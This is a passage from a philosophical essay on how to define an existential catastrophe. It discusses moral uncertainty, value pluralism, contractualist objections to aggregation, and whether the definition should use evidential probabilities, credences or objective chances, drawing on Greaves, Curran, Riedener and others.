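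One way to set the rate is to find something that both theories value. The total view and the view that only present people count both value the welfare of present people, so we can give a point of that welfare the same weight in each. For someone with 1% confidence in the total view and 99% in the other, the benchmark is 0.01 × 80,200 + 0.99 × 200 = 1,000. Plateau loses 0.01 × 74,000 = 740, or 74% of the benchmark. It is therefore a catastrophe at a 50% threshold, even though this person is almost sure that it does no harm.

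Another way is to give each theory the same range, so that the gap between its best and worst outcomes always counts as 1. Plateau's loss is then less than 1% for the person with 1% confidence in the total view, and only 46% even for someone equally confident in both theories. Some philosophers prefer to equalise the variance, a statistical measure of spread, but they too must decide which outcomes to include. Mogensen notes that if we include only the two options in a given choice, that choice can never matter more on one theory than on another.

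The theories' values might also already be on a common scale. Or each person might be free to choose any exchange rate as long as they stick to it, in which case people could disagree about Plateau even if they had the same confidence in each theory and agreed about every fact.

Greaves and Ord find that when the number of possible future people is large enough, the total view or a critical-level view usually outweighs its rivals. In their example, people give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone who compares the theories by giving present people's welfare the same weight in both should therefore make the sacrifice if they have more than 1% confidence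 in the total view.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject averaging because of such results. A method does not seem like much of a compromise when it lets a theory we think is almost certainly false decide the most important questions. Averaging also does not reliably favour survival. Mogensen points out that plausible theories which add up welfare set the critical level at zero or above, so averaging over them can only raise it above the totalist's zero, which makes the future look worse than it does to a totalist.

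Greaves and Ord also set aside theories on which some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. This excludes the version of the person-affecting view in which a happy life can absorb both harms and benefits. Someone who gives that view any real weight could not calculate an average, even if everyone agreed on how to compare the other theories.

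## Objections from ethical pluralism and from views that reject adding up harms

The extinction benchmark treats the value of humanity's future as a quantity, so that an event can remove half of it or nine-tenths. Ethical pluralists doubt that such a quantity exists, because they think justice, knowledge, culture and wellbeing are each good in their own right and can't be added up on a common scale. Other philosophers accept that wellbeing can be measured but deny that many people's small claims can add up to outweigh one person's large claim. People in both groups may well think extinction would be terrible, but they have reasons to distrust calculations of how much value an event would remove.

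### How a ranking produces numbers

We can't measure value directly, so a defender of the expected-value definition has to explain how to assign numbers to it. The standard explanation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It starts from a ranking of gambles, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If the ranking meets four conditions, we can give every outcome a number such that higher-ranked gambles always have a higher expected value.

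- Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

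The numbers have no natural zero or unit, but they fix how large one difference is compared with another, which is all the extinction benchmark needs. Suppose someone thinks that the global tyranny of Dictatorship is exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of Extinction and a 5% chance of the future we would otherwise expect. For her, Dictatorship removes 95% of the value of humanity's future. She can reach this figure by comparing gambles, without any unit of justice or happiness.

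A pluralist can therefore use the definition if she can always make such comparisons, but often she can't. In one possible future, Republic, people live in fair and equal societies but discover little. In another, Academy, they produce science and art beyond anything we know, under a class system that shuts most of them out of power. The pluralist thinks neither future is better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to Republic, such as slightly faster courts, would make it better than Academy. She doesn't think it would, so she considers Republic neither better than Academy, nor worse, nor equally good, and her ranking is incomplete.

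Suppose humanity is heading for Academy when a revolution puts it on course for Republic. No percentage describes the loss, not even 0%, which would mean that the two futures were equally good. A critic may say that the pluralist is merely unsure which future is better and would find out by reflecting more. That may be true in some cases, but it is hard to see what more she could learn about Republic and Academy.

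Continuity fails for anyone who thinks that no gain in knowledge could justify even the slightest risk to freedom. This person ranks a free and learned world above a free and ignorant one, and ranks both above a learned tyranny. But they consider any gamble between the free, learned world and the tyranny worse than the free, ignorant world, however small the chance of tyranny. The loss of all our knowledge would then be smaller than any positive percentage of the loss of freedom.

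Independence can conflict with fairness. If two patients need the same kidney, and it would be equally good for either to get it, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than just giving the kidney to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Defenders of independence usually answer that the unfairness is part of the outcome, so receiving a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism.

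### What an incomplete ranking can still settle

Suppose the pluralist scores justice and knowledge separately, on a scale where 0 is what extinction would leave and 100 is what we would otherwise expect. She thinks justice deserves 30% to 70% of the total weight, and that no figure in this range is more correct than another. The scores below are invented.

| Event | Justice left | Knowledge left | Loss if justice has 30% of the weight | Loss if justice has 70% of the weight |
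|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent collapse of civilisation | 5 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Dictatorship | 0 | 20 | 86% | 94% |
| Plateau | 100 | 10 | 63% | 27% |

At a 50% loss threshold, the collapse and Dictatorship are existential catastrophes whichever weight she uses. Plateau, which is fair but stops inventing, is an existential catastrophe on some of her weightings and not on others, so for her there is no answer to whether it is one. At a 90% threshold, the same is true of Dictatorship. The collapse would still qualify even if she allowed justice any weight from 0% to 100%, because it destroys nearly all of both goods.

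Incomparability therefore matters much less for the worst events than for the disputed ones. A pluralist forecaster could publish two probabilities, one for events that are catastrophes on every reasonable weighting of values and another for events that are catastrophes on at least one. The gap between them would show how much of the forecast depends on unsettled questions of value.

This method still assumes that she can score each good separately and that the scores contribute independently. Someone who thinks knowledge is worthless in an unjust society would need a different formula. But the definition itself can do without scores. If we rearrange Greaves's inequality, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

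E[V if C] < (1 − α) × E[V] + α × E[V if X],

where X is extinction and α is the loss threshold, as before. The right side is the expected value of a gamble. At a 90% threshold, the formula asks whether our prospects after the event would be worse than a 90% chance of immediate, painless extinction and a 10% chance that everything continues as before. Anyone who can rank these two prospects can apply the definition, whatever their ranking is based on and whether or not it meets the four conditions elsewhere. Someone who cannot rank them has found a borderline case.

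### Reasons to fear extinction that don't depend on total wellbeing

Pluralists also need a reason to think that extinction would be very bad, and philosophers have offered several that do not involve adding up happy lives. Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our own death. In another of his cases, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile and no more children are born. He thinks many of our activities would seem pointless in these cases. A scientist might see little reason to begin a fifty-year cancer research project, and even writing a novel might lose some of its appeal. Scheffler's explanation is that we value these activities partly as contributions to a human history that will continue after us, and that valuing something partly involves wanting it to last.

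Plateau mostly passes Scheffler's test, because teachers will still have pupils and novelists will still have readers for a billion years. Inventors, though, may feel that their work has lost its purpose. Dictatorship fails the test if the regime destroys the traditions people care about. For example, a scholar who has spent her life preserving a language gets no comfort from humanity's survival if nobody will be allowed to speak that language.

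Johann Frick bases the case for preventing human extinction on the value of humanity itself. As Fanciullo explains Frick's view, humanity is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and responding properly to that value requires being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. This doesn't commit anyone to creating as many people as possible, just as someone who loves a painting wants to preserve it but need not want a million copies.

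On this view Plateau is not a catastrophe, since humanity survives and flourishes in it. Dictatorship is harder to judge, because humanity survives there too. Totalists have trouble with a tyranny so populous that its total happiness is very high, a problem Owen Clifton also raises in an abstract posted by Queen's University. Frick has a similar problem if humanity's mere existence is what has value. He could answer that humanity is valuable for what human beings can do and create. A regime that permanently prevented most of this would then destroy much of the value, even if the species survived.

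Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, draws three arguments from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. One is that human beings have a natural purpose, which includes a duty to continue the species. Aquinas thought this duty fell on humanity as a group, so individuals could remain celibate. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would fail in it collectively and irreversibly, and could no longer fulfil any other part of our purpose. Another concerns pride, which for Aquinas means claiming powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and dies. A species that wiped itself out with weapons it wrongly thought it could control would have claimed such powers on an astronomical scale.

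The remaining argument is that human beings are the only bodily creatures able to know God, so their extinction would remove the most valuable part of the physical world. Riedener contrasts this with standard utilitarianism, under which a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun. He adds that non-Christians can accept versions of all three arguments if they believe we ought to fulfil our nature, accept our limits and recognise a special value in humanity.

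Riedener compares extinction with a good future very close to Plateau, in which 10 billion people at a time live very good lives on Earth for a billion years. Aquinas's warning against pride may even count in favour of a civilisation that stops inventing dangerous machines. Riedener concentrates on extinction that we cause ourselves and sets lasting dystopias aside, but some of his reasoning applies to them. People under Dictatorship would still have children and their special dignity. However, Aquinas also thought we have a natural inclination to seek the truth, which a regime could frustrate for ever, and rulers who claimed the power of life and death over everyone would be guilty of pride on a similar scale.

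All three philosophers can explain why extinction would be terrible without relying on total utilitarianism, but none of their arguments clearly implies that Plateau would be terrible. Someone who used these arguments to define "value" would count fewer outcomes as existential catastrophes than Bostrom does, and would include Dictatorship only if the regime suppressed enough of what makes human life valuable.

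### Who could complain about extinction

Contractualists ask what we can justify to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions on the objections people can raise to a principle. People may object only to what the principle would do to them, so nobody can complain that it lowers the total wellbeing in the world. And we must compare objections one person at a time, so a hundred people's headaches cannot combine to outweigh one person's death.

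Finneron-Burns applies this to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), and considers four reasons one might think it wrong to cause extinction. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because the unborn would never exist to object and the end of civilisation is not in itself a harm to any particular person.

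The manner of extinction therefore matters greatly. A war that kills everybody wrongs billions of people. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, apparently nobody would have a complaint, although the future would be just as empty. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption that people who might never exist have no claim on us. That question belongs to population ethics, but contractualists face another problem even if future people have the same claims as anyone else.

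### One chance in a million for eight billion people

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. It can pay for a treatment that will save Maria, who will certainly die without it, or it can reduce everyone's risk of death from one in a million to zero. With 8 billion people, the second project saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If we add up expected lives, it is 8,000 times as good as saving Maria.

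But the project removes only a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of the 8 billion people. Maria will die without the treatment, so her claim is about a million times as strong as any of theirs. If we have to compare claims one by one, she wins, and she would still win if there were 8 trillion people on the other side.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, uses a similar choice to argue that longtermism conflicts with views that reject adding up different people's claims. In her first case, Late Train, a driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong not to pull the lever, however many passengers there are. One explanation is that nobody experiences the sum of all the delays, so there is no single great harm to set against the man's death.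 Another is that even counting the delays would be disrespectful to him when his life is at stake.

A critic may reply that the one-in-a-million risk is different, because thousands of people will die. Whether this reply works depends on how we assign claims when we don't know who will be harmed. On an ex ante view, each named person has a claim equal to the improvement in their own prospects. On an ex post view, we consider the claims of whoever would suffer the harm, and weight each claim by how much the project changes the chance that somebody suffers it.

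Curran's Side Effects case shows how far the ex ante and ex post views can diverge. Exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, and nobody can tell which one. A pill would save that person but make everyone who takes it feel sick. Avoiding the sickness is worth more to each person than removing a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the pill is in nobody's interest ex ante. Ex post, one person has a claim to be saved from death, while the others can only object to nausea.

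If the 8 billion risks are independent, like the risks of separate accidents, the ex post view supports the government's second project. That project will almost certainly prevent between 7,700 and 8,300 deaths. Thousands of people can each make a claim as strong as Maria's, and Curran notes that contractualists generally allow us to save the greater number when claims are equally strong.

The risk of extinction is different. Suppose the one-in-a-million risk comes from a single asteroid that would kill everyone. Then either all 8 billion people die or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which 8,000 die. The government can be 99.9999% sure that the project will save no one. So even on the ex post view, each of the 8 billion claims has only a millionth of its full strength, and Maria's claim is again the strongest.

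| Way of judging | 8 billion independent risks | One event that would kill everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected lives | Remove the risk | Remove the risk |
| Comparing ex ante claims one by one | Save Maria | Save Maria |
| Comparing ex post claims one by one | Remove the risk | Save Maria |

Curran concludes that two projects with the same expected value don't always deserve the same treatment. How we should treat them depends on what we can reasonably expect to happen, because that determines what we could say to Maria to justify letting her die. Telling her that thousands of others will live is different from telling her that her death will almost certainly make no difference to anybody.

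### Allowing some claims to add up

Many philosophers who are persuaded by Late Train would still save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. They hold partially aggregative views, which let claims add up if they are strong enough to be "relevant" to the competing claim. Curran's test for relevance adapts an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A claim is relevant only if someone could permissibly avoid that harm instead of saving another person from the larger one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to deaths.

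Small risks of death seem to fail the test as well. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing involves a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong for him not to cross. If a tiny risk does not excuse Harry from saving one child, then people facing such risks may not add them up to outweigh Maria's life.

This part of the argument weakens as the reduction in risk grows. Suppose a project would cut the chance that everyone dies in the next decade from 2% to 1%, lowering each person's risk of dying that way by one percentage point. Many people would think Harry could permissibly refuse to cross a road if he had a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on the way. A claim of that size can pass the test, and if a partially aggregative view allows 8 billion such claims to add up, they far outweigh Maria's. The view would therefore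 support large, effective efforts to prevent extinction soon, but not efforts that reduce the risk by only a tiny amount.

Curran's main target is work to help people in the very far future, whose prospects she thinks we can rarely change by more than a tiny amount. In the published version, *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) responds to the objection that some long-run risks are high to begin with. She argues that the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce the risk, so a large risk that we can barely affect still produces weak claims. She allows exceptions for projects with fairly predictable effects, such as leaving money in trust.

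Another objection is that an ex post view could decide which claims are relevant before reducing them for improbability. Each of the 8 billion deaths would then count as relevant to Maria's, and even after being reduced to a millionth, they would add up to 8,000 deaths. Curran replies that this would make the view absurdly cautious. Suppose a new flight path would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's possible death counted at full strength when we judged relevance, it would exclude every passenger's claim to save time, and we could never open the route.

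### The volcano above the city

Some readers will think that an argument for spending the asteroid budget on saving Maria shows a flaw in contractualism. Curran takes this objection seriously and describes a case that strengthens it. A volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either remove the danger, which would save 5,000 lives in expectation, or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. Governments surely ought to protect cities from volcanoes, yet the reasoning so far implies that this government should treat Donald.

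She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. If a government protected 6,000 such cities with independent risks, it would have about a 95% chance of preventing at least one eruption. It could then tell 6,000 patients like Donald that the programme would almost certainly save millions of lives. Curran doubts that this helps with catastrophes in the far future, because each project changes the probabilities so little that a programme would need an impractical number of projects.

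Curran admits that the solution has problems. With 2,400 cities, the chance of saving anyone would be about 70%, and a claim to that chance is still weaker than a claim to certain rescue. Comparing claims one by one would therefore rule out a very sensible programme, though a partially aggregative view could support it. A useless project could also be justified by joining a programme that works well without it, as long as the project does no harm and doesn't burden anyone else too much.

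She also points to a difference between volcanoes and distant catastrophes. We know how to evacuate a city, so a good evacuation plan will probably save lives if we wait long enough for an eruption. Waiting doesn't make us more confident that a project we start today will prevent a catastrophe in 100,000 years. This difference is real, but it separates the near future from the far future more neatly than it separates extinction from other disasters. For example, a working asteroid defence could prevent extinction, yet it is more like an evacuation plan than an attempt to influence the politics of a distant galaxy.

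Curran finds it plausible both that we must save the man in Late Train and that we may work to prevent catastrophes, but she suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow both. Her argument can therefore be used in either direction. For example, someone who is sure that governments should guard against rare disasters has a reason to let at least some small claims add up.

### Classifying a catastrophe and deciding what to do about it

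Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, traces the dispute about adding up welfare to *Should the Numbers Count?*, a 1977 paper by John Taurek. One could conclude from Taurek's paper either that an event isn't an existential catastrophe, because the losses of different people don't add up to a larger loss, or that it is one but nobody has an overriding duty to prevent it.

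Curran argues only for something like the second view. She grants that work on the far future may do the most good, but denies that we must therefore do it. She sets aside as implausible the stronger view that many small harms can never be worse than one large harm. Someone who accepts everything she says can still use the expected-value definition and agree that the asteroid threatens an existential catastrophe, even though they would save Maria instead.

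Even the stronger view would change few classifications, because the losses in a typical existential catastrophe aren't small for the people who suffer them. Extinction by asteroid kills everyone, and Dictatorship ruins whole lives. If an event halves the total value of people's lives without changing the number of people, the average value of a life also halves. Small harms such as headaches and late trains could never reach a loss threshold of 50% in such a case.

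Longtermists sometimes argue that the stakes are so high that we must do what is best. Pettigrew reports Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their favoured projects have so much more expected goodness than the alternatives that even people who reject consequentialism should prioritise them. This is persuasive if one's other duties give way when enough good is at stake, but less so to someone who would stop the train however many passengers it carried, because she considers the number of small claims on the other side irrelevant.

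Riedener shows that the duty to avoid a catastrophe can also be stricter than the expected value of avoiding it suggests. He considers causing our own extinction through carelessness a breach of a negative duty, like speeding through a pedestrian crossing to get to a meeting on time. We can't make up for it by giving more to charity. But he also thinks we must not kill an innocent scientist to reduce the risk, and that allowing a natural extinction might be less grave than causing one. We might therefore have a stricter duty to avoid a war than to prevent an asteroid impact, even if both would destroy the same future and count as equally large existential catastrophes.

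Contractualists also have difficulty classifying existential catastrophes, because contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong and doesn't rank outcomes. They need a substitute for goodness by which to rank futures, and might use the strongest complaint that anyone living in each future could make. Dictatorship would then be far worse than a peaceful extinction in which everyone chose not to have children. But a free and happy world in which one person suffered as badly as the regime's worst-treated prisoner would be just as bad as the dictatorship, so this ranking doesn't distinguish an existential catastrophe from a single atrocity. Counting how many people have very strong complaints would fix this, but it would also let some claims add up.

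A simpler substitute is to ask which future someone would want for humanity if they cared about everybody and everything else worth caring about. A contractualist can accept the resulting ranking without letting it determine what people owe each other. She could then say that the peaceful extinction would be an immense loss, and therefore an existential catastrophe, even though the last generation had wronged nobody.

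## Whose probabilities the expected-value definition should use

People who agree about how good each possible future would be may still disagree about how likely it is, and expected value depends on both. One way to avoid this disagreement is to leave probabilities out of the definition. Greaves considers an ex post version, which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, regardless of what people expected at the time.

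### Judging events by what in fact happens

The ex post definition still allows people to talk about risk, since preventing a tyranny that would probably last for ever reduces existential risk. It has difficulty with seemingly harmless acts that have terrible consequences. It counts helping the stranger across the road in Greaves's example as an existential catastrophe, because doing so happened to lead to a permanent tyranny.

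That sounds odd, but it wouldn't lead anyone to make a bad decision. The helper can't trace the consequences in advance, and walking past might just as easily have led to a tyranny, so nobody has a reason to spend money on keeping people from crossing roads.

Greaves rejects the requirement that a catastrophe be terrible in itself, which someone who still dislikes the label could insist on. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami would meet this requirement because the deaths were part of the tsunami, but the road crossing would not, since nothing terrible happens during it. The requirement would also exclude the cases the term is for, because most of the harm from an existential catastrophe comes afterwards. A tyranny might take over in a single day with less bloodshed than the tsunami, and we would call it existential because of the centuries that followed.

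Another option is to count only consequences that follow fairly predictably, or that would have followed even if the details had been slightly different. If the helper had walked a little faster, the tyranny might never have arisen. But predictability depends on what people could know at the time, so this option is already close to an ex ante definition. Greaves thinks it may be more natural just to use expected value.

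### Credences, evidence and chances

The simplest probabilities to use are a person's own credences, meaning how confident they are of each outcome. But people's confidence can change for irrelevant reasons. Greaves points out that a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity, but the tingle would not be an existential catastrophe.

Evidential probabilities avoid this problem. They measure how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. A juror who dislikes the defendant's face may be certain of his guilt even though the evidence makes it unlikely. Ord's risk estimates in *The Precipice* are meant to be evidential probabilities, because nobody can measure the frequency of an event that can happen only once. Evidential probabilities still vary between people with different evidence, and they change as people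 learn more. Some philosophers also doubt that a body of evidence always supports exactly one set of probabilities. If they are right, some events will count as catastrophes on one reasonable set but not on another.

Objective chances are supposed to be features of the world. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, whatever anyone knows about it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have objective probabilities in mind, but they don't explain what makes a probability objective.

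When Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report was discussed online in 2015, one reader objected that extinction is a fact whatever anybody thinks, whereas anything defined by expected value is "in the eye of the beholder". The reader suggested that, for Christians, conclusive proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. One of the report's authors replied that they had deliberately left value subjective but had specified objective probabilities so that merely discovering bad news wouldn't count as a catastrophe. Asked where such probabilities come from, the author suggested averaging the views of many hypothetical observers, or imagining an outsider who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". The reader didn't see how averaging subjective opinions could produce something objective.

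The definition depends on the beholder's values, but it need not depend on the beholder's own probability estimates. Two people with the same evidence can check each other's probabilities even if they disagree about religion. Using the probabilities of an imaginary outsider is harder to defend, because we have to decide how much the outsider knows. An outsider who knew everything would know how the future turns out, which would bring us back to the ex post definition.

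### When bad news looks like a catastrophe

We also need to decide what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss of expected value. Greaves starts from the probabilities that the evidence supports now and asks what they become if we suppose that the event happens. Checking whether people's probabilities get worse after the event wouldn't work for extinction, which leaves nobody whose probabilities could change. There are two ways to suppose that the event happens, and they give different results in a case Greaves calls Secret lock-in.

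Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Then secret documents leak and everybody finds out.

Suppose recovery is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the same as extinction. Before any leak, the public's evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, so the expected value of the future is 90. There is a 1% chance both that the regime is permanent and that documents proving it will leak. The public is sure that no such documents would appear if the regime were temporary.

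| Possibility | Before the leak | Conditioning on the leak | Imaging on the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent regime, documents leak | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Permanent regime, no leak | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporary regime, misleading documents appear | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Temporary regime, no documents | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | 90 | 0 | 90 |

To condition on an event, we discard every possibility in which it doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 100%. Only the top row remains, so the expected value falls from 90 to 0. The leak therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, although it only told people about a disaster that had already happened.

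Counterfactual imaging moves probability instead of discarding it. For each possibility in which the event doesn't happen, we ask what would have followed if it had, and move the probability there. Leaking the documents doesn't change whether the regime is permanent, so the 9% moves to the top row and the 90% moves to the third row, in which the documents are convincing but wrong. The expected value is still 90, so the leak isn't a catastrophe.

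We are asking what a leak of such documents would change. Imaging is therefore meant to exclude the objection that if they leaked, the regime would probably be permanent, because that objection reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. Such reasoning is fine for working out what a leak would be evidence of.

### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

A puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 illustrates the difference between the two methods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both.

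Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we condition on each choice, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But the choice can't affect whether the million is already there. If we use imaging, the probability that the closed box is full is the same for both choices, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Taking one box is a sign of wealth but doesn't cause it, and the same is true of the leak and permanence.

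People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists, who favour taking both, reply that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Greaves's use of imaging doesn't depend on who is right, because a person who would take one box can still distinguish a disease from its symptoms and want the word "catastrophe" to apply to the disease.

Another reader in the 2015 discussion worried that if bad news counts as a catastrophe, people should protect expected value by not investigating existential risks. Not investigating would be a mistake even if we used conditioning. Suppose the public in Secret lock-in could find out for certain whether the regime is permanent. The expected value would have a 10% chance of falling to 0 and a 90% chance of rising to 100, so its average would still be 90. As Greaves also points out, people can't reduce their chance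 of bad news without giving up some chance of good news. They would also lose the chance to act on what they learned. Whether the leak counts as a catastrophe is therefore only a question of what to call it.

### How the description of an event matters

Imaging gives the right answer in Secret lock-in only if we describe the events carefully. People can't discover that a regime is permanent unless it is, so if we image on "people discover that the regime is permanent", all the probability moves to permanence and the expected value still falls to 0. We have to image on the appearance of convincing documents instead, because these could be misleading.

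The takeover has the opposite problem. Suppose the future would have been worth 100 without the regime, and people at the time reasonably gave such a regime a 10% chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers the expected value only from 100 to 90, which isn't a catastrophe at any of the usual thresholds. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and makes itself permanent" lowers it to 0. Both descriptions are true of the takeover, but only the second gives the verdict Greaves wants. Using the second is acceptable, since we often describe past events using facts that came out later. But then people may live through an existential catastrophe without being able to tell, even on an ex ante definition.

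A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report suggested the simpler approach of judging past expected values using everything we know now. After the leak, people would conclude that their prospects had been worth 0 ever since the takeover, so the takeover, not the leak, would count as the catastrophe. This works well here, but it becomes more like the ex post definition as people learn more. Once they knew that a dangerous period had ended safely, they would have to say that its dangers had not lowered the expected value of their future.

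### Catastrophes that are already part of the evidence

Using evidential probabilities causes another problem with past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023, the evidence includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, whether we use conditioning or imaging, and no expected value is lost. The definition therefore seems to imply that it would be false to say in 2023 that the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

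Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". Her main answer is that an event counts as a catastrophe relative to a time. When we ask in 2023 whether the takeover *was* a catastrophe, we should use the probabilities that people's evidence supported before it happened.

She also compares it to the "problem of old evidence" in the philosophy of science. According to a common view, an observation supports a theory if learning it makes the theory more probable. But astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity. They were already certain of it, so it couldn't raise the theory's probability, yet it was obviously good evidence. There must be some solution to that problem, and Greaves expects a similar one to work for old catastrophes.

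A catastrophe that everyone already expects raises the same difficulty. If an asteroid is certain to kill everyone in fifty years, the current expected value already reflects the impact, so supposing that it happens doesn't lower it. One could instead compare our prospects with what they would be if the asteroid missed. Neither problem need affect decisions, because nobody in 2023 can prevent something that happened in 2010, and if people can still deflect the asteroid, the impact isn't certain.

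### Chances in a world that may be deterministic

Objective chances would avoid the problem of old catastrophes. If a takeover had happened in 2010, the objective chance of a good future would have fallen that year, whatever anybody knew then or knows now. Greaves uses objective chances in the definition mentioned earlier that compares expected value at two dates.

This approach fails if the chances come from microphysics, the physics of the smallest particles, and microphysics is deterministic. The exact state of the world at any time would then fix everything that happens later, so the future we actually get would always have had a chance of 100%. Expected value would always equal actual value and could never fall, so even human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe. The fundamental laws may be probabilistic, as they are on standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, but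 whether a tyranny is a catastrophe shouldn't depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Some philosophers think that a deterministic world would have no chances other than 0 and 1. *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) examines Jonathan Schaffer's argument for this view. Schaffer argues that chance should guide belief, so if a reasonable person knows the laws of nature and the whole past, their confidence in an event should equal its chance. In a deterministic world, such a person could work out whether a coin will land heads, so the chance of heads must be 0 or 1.

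Glynn replies that the same event can have different chances at different levels of description. For example, if two pea plants each carry two different versions of the gene for pea shape and of the gene for colour, their offspring has a 25% chance of inheriting matching pairs of both genes. This law of genetics could hold in a deterministic world too. Glynn argues that it is a genuine law, so the 25% is a genuine chance.

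*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) argues that a probability like this 25% doesn't just reflect our ignorance of the particles. Suppose we describe a coin toss in everyday terms, such as the shape of the coin and how someone throws it. Many arrangements of particles fit that description, and some lead to heads while others lead to tails, so even someone who knew every everyday fact would find that more than one outcome was possible. A gambler who doesn't realise that the coin is bent, by contrast, is ignorant, because he has the everyday chance wrong. List and Pivato conclude that we can distinguish chance from ignorance separately at each level of description.

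Greaves calls the chances in our ordinary large-scale theories of the world "macrotheoretical". John F. Kennedy seems to have had something like this in mind when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". Macrotheoretical chances handle Secret lock-in well because a full large-scale description of the world would include the regime's AI technology. The takeover therefore lowers the expected value to 0, and the leak doesn't change it. With these chances, we also don't need to choose our descriptions of the events so carefully.

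The disadvantage of using chances is that we have to choose a level of description. Suppose a dictatorship has a 30% chance of collapsing according to the best political theory. A theory that also includes biology gives it an 80% chance, because the ruler and all the possible heirs have the same fatal disease. If the future would otherwise be worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the takeover loses 70% of the expected value under the first theory and 20% under the second. Greaves thinks that one level might be the right one, or that whether something is an existential catastrophe might depend on the level we choose. She leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because they are less complicated, but says that someone more worried about old catastrophes could reasonably prefer chances.

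The choice matters less to forecasters than it seems, because they have to estimate objective chances from their evidence anyway. Two forecasters who prefer different definitions may therefore use the same numbers. They are more likely to disagree in hindsight about whether an event was as dangerous as it had seemed.

### Whether the future has an expected value

There may be a worse problem with both evidential probabilities and personal credences. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that on either kind of probability the future may have no expected value at all. One argument uses the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the result is worth 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*, as a gain if *n* is odd and as a loss if it is even. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives

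1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the total approaches about 0.69, but we can get any total by adding the same terms in a different order. The game therefore has no expected value. If there is any chance that somebody will one day play it with real lives at stake, the future as a whole has no expected value either. Wilkinson accepts that we may know this will never happen, and finds a second argument more convincing.

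This problem does affect decisions. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and we compare options only by expected value, then nothing we do is better than anything else. Wilkinson proposes a stronger theory that can rank such options without giving extra weight to avoiding risk. It might also make the definition of existential catastrophe workable, because that definition can be stated as a comparison between two gambles. But we still couldn't say that an event had removed 60% of the expected value.

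### The unused weapon and the ten small losses

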